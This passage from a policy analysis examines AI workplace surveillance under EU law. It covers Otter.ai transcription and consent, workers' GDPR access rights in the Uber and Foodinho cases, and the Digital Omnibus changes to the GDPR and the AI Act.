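The chapter is more persuasive on safety. Vendors promise to automate inspections and predict accidents, and Ponce Del Castillo and Molè object that employers may accept these promises without checking them. After an accident, an employer could blame the injured worker for ignoring the system's advice, or blame the system. Ponce Del Castillo and Molè cite research that links effective safety management to a culture of prevention shared by managers and workers, which software cannot supply. Still, some automated prevention, such as a gas detector that measures the air, is plainly useful and need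 not involve watching anyone.

### The case of Otter.ai

An employee, as well as a manager, can introduce surveillance at work. Ponce Del Castillo's case study of the transcription tool Otter.ai, *AI Note-Takers at Work* (Social Europe, 2026), begins with a single employee who connects the tool to a calendar. Otter.ai can then join meetings on Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet as a participant, record them and transcribe them live. It can start without the user doing anything, and it stores the data on servers in the United States. The record of a meeting about a colleague's sick leave could be stored there without the colleague knowing.

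Otter.ai makes the account holder responsible for getting everyone else's permission. Ponce Del Castillo argues that this would probably not produce valid consent under the GDPR, because one participant cannot consent for the others and employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. *AI risks for employers and employees*, another version of the article, says outright that such consent is not valid.

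Ponce Del Castillo says that the imbalance of power makes employees' consent to being recorded invalid, yet she advises organisations to record only with the explicit consent of all participants. Recording without valid consent is not necessarily unlawful, because the GDPR offers other legal bases, including an organisation's legitimate interests. An employer would need one of these to record its own staff, and would need to give them a real way to opt out.

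Under the GDPR, whoever is responsible for the recording must also tell participants about it, meet the conditions for sending data to the United States and keep the data secure. They need a specific exemption to record health information or trade union matters. A secret recording may also count as a data breach that the organisation has to report, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation. When an employee installs the tool alone, it is less clear who is responsible as the "controller". The employer must still secure its own systems, and Ponce Del Castillo advises employers to block such tools and to consult workers' representatives before approving any.

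Ponce Del Castillo says Otter.ai's transcription tool would "presumably" be high-risk under the AI Act when used at work, because the company advertises "sentiment analytics" and productivity features. That depends on how the employer uses it, since the high-risk list would cover using the transcripts to evaluate staff but does not cover turning speech into text.

The US lawsuit, *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, began in California in August 2025. The plaintiff, who did not use Otter.ai himself, alleges that the company recorded people like him without their consent and used their conversations to train its models. He is suing under federal and Californian privacy and computer misuse laws. The court consolidated the claims in October, and in January 2026 the case was still at an early stage. Ponce Del Castillo takes it as evidence that the risks are "already materialising in court". The case shows that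 such tools can get a company sued, but by then no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

### What workers report

The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of AI at work. The survey covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states and found that 30 per cent used AI tools such as chatbots, mostly for writing, translation and other text tasks. Workers reported largely positive experiences and said AI had made their work easier.

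This does not contradict Ponce Del Castillo much, because workers can like using a chatbot and still resent being monitored. In the same survey, 37 per cent said their employer used AI or other digital tools to monitor their working hours, and 24 per cent had their schedules set automatically. The Commission notes that monitoring and management technologies can raise stress and reduce autonomy, particularly in transport and mining, but its summary includes no estimate of the size of these effects.

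The 37 per cent does not measure surveillance in her sense, because it includes tools that do not use AI and because recording hours can protect workers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that employers must have a system for measuring daily working time, so that they respect the limits on it. But workers cannot report monitoring they do not know about, so a survey will tend to miss the invisible monitoring that worries her most.

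A survey taken at one point in time cannot show that monitoring causes stress. Transport companies, for example, may monitor drivers heavily because the work was already dangerous and closely timed. The research that Ponce Del Castillo and Vincent Mandinaud cite in their 2024 chapter has a similar limit, since it finds that new technology "can be associated with" job strain and a faster pace of work. To establish cause, researchers would have to follow the same workers from before a system is introduced until well after. Employers who assessed a system in advance and repeated the assessment later, as Ponce Del Castillo proposes, would collect some of that evidence.

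## Data rights at work and the Digital Omnibus

An employer that assesses its own software decides what to look for and keeps the results. Ponce Del Castillo looks to data protection law to let workers check for themselves. In *The Digital Omnibus* (Social Europe, 2026), she calls the right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR a "gateway right" because people need it before they can use their other data rights. Workers can't challenge a decision based on a hidden score until they know that the score exists and how it affected the decision.

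### Access and explanation

Six Uber drivers tested this in the Dutch courts. They asked for their personal data and information on how Uber's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber in 2023 to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. It made a similar order against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In a related case, four drivers contested the closure of their accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber could not show that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

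Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions, but lawyers long disagreed about how much that required. In 2020 Ponce Del Castillo asked for explanations that a worker could understand and use to contest a decision. The EU's Court of Justice set much the same standard in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

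The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* adds that a company claiming trade secrets must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights. The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. A warehouse worker might learn that two fewer late scans would have saved their bonus, and could then check whether the scanner was broken on the days those scans were recorded.

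This ruling helps workers only where the decision is fully automated. If a manager clicks "approve", the employer can argue that it was not fully automated, although Uber lost that argument for three drivers. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in this respect, because it gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human took the final decision.

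Another weakness of access requests is that each worker sees only their own data. A woman who learns her productivity score cannot tell whether the system scores women lower than men. To find out, someone has to compare many workers' data, and unions are the obvious candidates.

Article 88 of the GDPR allows specific rules on employees' data to be set by collective agreement as well as by law. These rules must protect workers' dignity and rights, including when employers monitor them. But no country has to adopt any, and in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a provision that only repeats the GDPR does not qualify as such a rule. Ponce Del Castillo, who already wanted a stronger Article 88 in 2020, now complains that the Digital Omnibus widens what companies may do with data without specifying how the changes fit with Article 88.

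### What existing law achieved at Foodinho

ETUI research contains some of the best evidence that workers can already get results. *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems* (Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues, 2023) examines Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, whose hidden score and continuous tracking of couriers were described earlier. The paper describes a collaboration between trade unions, data protection authorities and specialists in reverse engineering, who find out what an app does by examining it from the outside. An access request yields only what the company chooses to hand over, but the data leaving a courier's phone can show whether the company's answer was complete.

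They conclude that the GDPR has proved "both robust and flexible". Later enforcement supports this conclusion. In November 2024 the Italian authority fined Foodinho a further €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders.

The study weakens the case for a separate directive, at least for complaints about secret tracking or undisclosed scores. The GDPR already covered what Foodinho did, so a new prohibition would have added little. Agosti and colleagues present their method as an alternative for workers while the unions waited for new legislation.

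This path is demanding, though, because few workplaces have a union that works with people who can take an app apart. The method also works better for software on a worker's own phone than for a program on the employer's servers. The authority fined the same company twice in about three years, so the first fine evidently did not fix every problem. And the GDPR gave the couriers no say over whether Foodinho should rate them at all, so the unions want a directive that would give workers that say. The study is therefore a better argument for funding authorities and union experts than for leaving the law as it is. It is also a strong argument against weakening the GDPR, which Ponce Del Castillo accuses the Commission of doing.

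### The case for simplification

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as a way to make European companies more competitive. It amends the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission expects it to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

In a survey of German firms by the digital industry association Bitkom, *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), nine in ten called for reform of the GDPR and its supervision, and half said data protection hampered their use of AI. The firms' main complaint was about documentation, however, and the Commission could cut paperwork without narrowing what counts as personal data or when workers can ask for it. The €5 billion also covers the whole package, so it is a poor guide to what employers would save from the changes that affect staff.

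Ponce Del Castillo had criticised this approach before the package appeared, warning in *Ctrl+Alt+Delete as Policy* (September 2025) of the risks of slashing regulation in pursuit of competitiveness. In *The Digital Omnibus* (Social Europe, 2025), she predicted that large American providers would be the main winners, because European firms attract far less investment in AI. She may be right about who gains most, but a small European company with no legal department could still benefit from simpler rules.

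Ponce Del Castillo's stronger reply, in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (2026), is that when companies document and disclose less, individuals, authorities and courts have to do more to uncover the facts. She also blames many of the present difficulties on uneven implementation and fragmented enforcement, which fewer obligations would not fix. Neither side has measured these effects. The Commission estimated the savings but did not carry out a full impact assessment, so it has no matching estimate of what workers would lose.

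### The changes to the AI Act

The package contains two proposals that have fared very differently. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act amendments in May 2026, and Parliament approved them in June. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the stated aim was to help companies comply with the law while keeping its main provisions and risk-based approach.

The Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff with a duty on itself and member states to encourage it. One of Ponce Del Castillo's two main complaints was that workers and unions would lose a legal basis for demanding training. Companies' duty is weaker now than it was in 2024, so her objection still applies at least in part.

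Her other complaint was about systems on the high-risk list that the provider considers exempt, for example because they do only preparatory work. The 2024 Act required providers to register these systems in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to drop that requirement and have providers keep their reasoning on file for the authorities. A works council could then not have looked up why the vendor of a recruitment tool considered it exempt from the strict rules. The negotiators kept the registration duty, as she had wanted.

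The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk employment systems, including the employer's duty to tell workers about such a system, from August 2026 to December 2027. She did not discuss this delay in her articles on the package, but it may matter more to workers than the changes she did discuss.

The final deal also removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules. Until then, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

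### Personal data and the analytics firm

The changes to the GDPR are still only a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament has one too. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb. In early December, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

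Ponce Del Castillo considers the new definition of personal data the most dangerous part of the package. Under the Commission's text, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to predict which of its 3,000 employees will resign. It compiles two years of records on their shifts, sick days and checkout speeds, replaces the names with random codes and sends the file to an analytics firm. Lawyers call such data pseudonymised, because the chain keeps the key that links codes to names. The firm returns a score for each code, and the chain matches the scores to its staff.

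The data is personal for the chain under both the present law and the amendment. The chain needs a lawful basis to process it, has to tell staff which recipients get their data, and must include the scores when an employee asks for access. Ponce Del Castillo's statement that almost any dataset could pass as non-personal is therefore too strong, at least for employers. In her earlier article, she makes the narrower point that analytics firms may regard their own part of the processing as outside the GDPR.

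A September 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, affects whether they can already do so. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed them in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that coded data is personal for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people behind it. But the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

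Ponce Del Castillo points out that the Court also found that data that is not personal for one organisation may become personal when it goes to someone who can identify the people it concerns, and that it is then indirectly personal for the sender too. She accuses the Commission of "selective codification" because its text adopts the Court's first finding but appears to exclude this one.

The supermarket example shows why the omission matters at work. The analytics firm sends its scores back to the supermarket chain, the only company that holds the key. Under the Court's reasoning, this could make the scores personal data for the firm too. But under the Commission's text, the firm could argue that a later recipient's ability to identify people doesn't make the scores personal data for the firm itself. An employee could still get the score from the chain but might have no right to ask the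 firm what it had kept, or whether it was using the records to build a product for other retailers.

The joint opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supports her on this. The two bodies urged lawmakers to reject the new definition because it generalises from a ruling that depended on specific facts. They also opposed a new Article 41a, which would let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

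White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council has kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation. If Parliament agrees, Ponce Del Castillo's most serious objection will have succeeded. But the *SRB* ruling will remain, so a firm that cannot identify anyone can still argue that some of its work falls outside the GDPR.

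### Using staff data to build AI

The Commission also proposed an Article 88c, under which companies could rely on their "legitimate interests" to process personal data when developing or operating AI. Ponce Del Castillo expects employers to use it to build scheduling and performance systems from personnel records, log files and staff messages. The change is limited, because the European Data Protection Board accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model if the company weighs them against people's rights. Stating this in the law would still make employers more confident about using workers' data this way.

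The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object. This would be better than the ordinary right, which a company can override for compelling reasons. But an employee may not dare to use the unconditional right against the person who decides on promotions.

The Council kept the provision and renumbered it 88bis. In *AI*, noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" and argues that its only safeguards are references to existing duties. White describes it more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis and the need for appropriate safeguards. If noyb is right, the Council's text is worse for workers than the one Ponce Del Castillo criticised, because it removes the unconditional right to object.

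A related amendment concerns sensitive data, which includes data about health and trade union membership. A company that trains a model on old staff emails will probably take in some of both. The Commission would allow this if the company tries to avoid collecting such data and removes any it finds. If removal takes disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to stop the data from influencing the system's output or reaching anyone else. In February 2026 Ponce Del Castillo objected that these safeguards start only once the data is in the system, and that they put technical convenience above fundamental rights.

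By July she had moved closer to the data protection authorities, who accept that some sensitive data is unavoidable in AI development. They want the exception to cover only sensitive data that remains incidentally, to require documented efforts to remove it, and to exclude anything users type into a system in operation. She now says a narrow exception "may be justified in exceptional circumstances". Since the Council also supports an exception, with added safeguards, the remaining dispute is mostly about how narrow it should be.

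She also worries about the proposed definition of scientific research, which would include commercial research that supports innovation. An employer testing a new way to rank its staff might describe the test as research and reuse data it had collected for payroll. The proposal says the GDPR's safeguards continue to apply, but she objects that it does not explain how they would work between an employer and its employees.

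She concedes that the proposal protects workers in one respect. The Commission would let small organisations with simple data, such as craftspeople and sports clubs, skip some privacy notices. Recital 36 classes employment as "data-intensive", so employers should not be able to use this exemption. This preserves workers' existing protection, but she notes that the package adds no safeguards specific to labour.

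### Automated decisions and access requests

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract. At present, a company's claim of necessity can be weakened if a human could make the decision equally effectively. The Commission's amendment would allow an automated decision to count as necessary even if a human could have made it. Ponce Del Castillo fears that employers would then make automation the default in hiring, appraisal and dismissal.

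Turki describes a study for ETUI in which Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec examined how four cases that workers or regulators had won, including those against Uber and Ola, might have gone under the amendments. They think Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers made automated fraud detection necessary.

That would not have settled the case in Uber's favour. The court's finding that no human had meaningfully intervened would stand, and Article 22 would still entitle the drivers to give their side and have a person review the decision. The newer Platform Work Directive also protects platform workers by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close their accounts. The amendment would probably do more harm to people in warehouses, shops and offices, who have no such rule. That gap is a reason to extend the platform rules to all workers, and it outweighs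 the argument against doing so from the Foodinho study.

The Commission would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It would also count overly broad requests as excessive. Companies do receive burdensome requests, including some from former employees who mainly want leverage in a settlement. But a worker who asks why an algorithm cut their hours is usually both protecting their data and preparing a dispute. In the original Dutch proceedings, Uber argued that the drivers were abusing their right of access. The court rejected this argument, but the amendment would give employers a stronger legal basis for making it again.

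Requests organised by unions would be especially vulnerable, because they tend to be broad and are often made to support a dispute. In a comment that Turki reports, Ponce Del Castillo is concerned that workers whose employer is monitoring them illegally may lose their case for lack of evidence. She also criticises a proposal that companies report data breaches to the authorities only if the risk to people is high, since some leaks of staff records would then be recorded only in the employer's internal files.

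The ETUI study is a legal prediction by two critics of the package, who chose cases in which access had worked. Judges might read the new grounds narrowly, especially as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Omnibus cannot change, also guarantees the right of access. But a worker whose employer refused a request would have to complain or sue to find out whether the refusal was lawful, and could meanwhile miss the deadline for contesting a dismissal.
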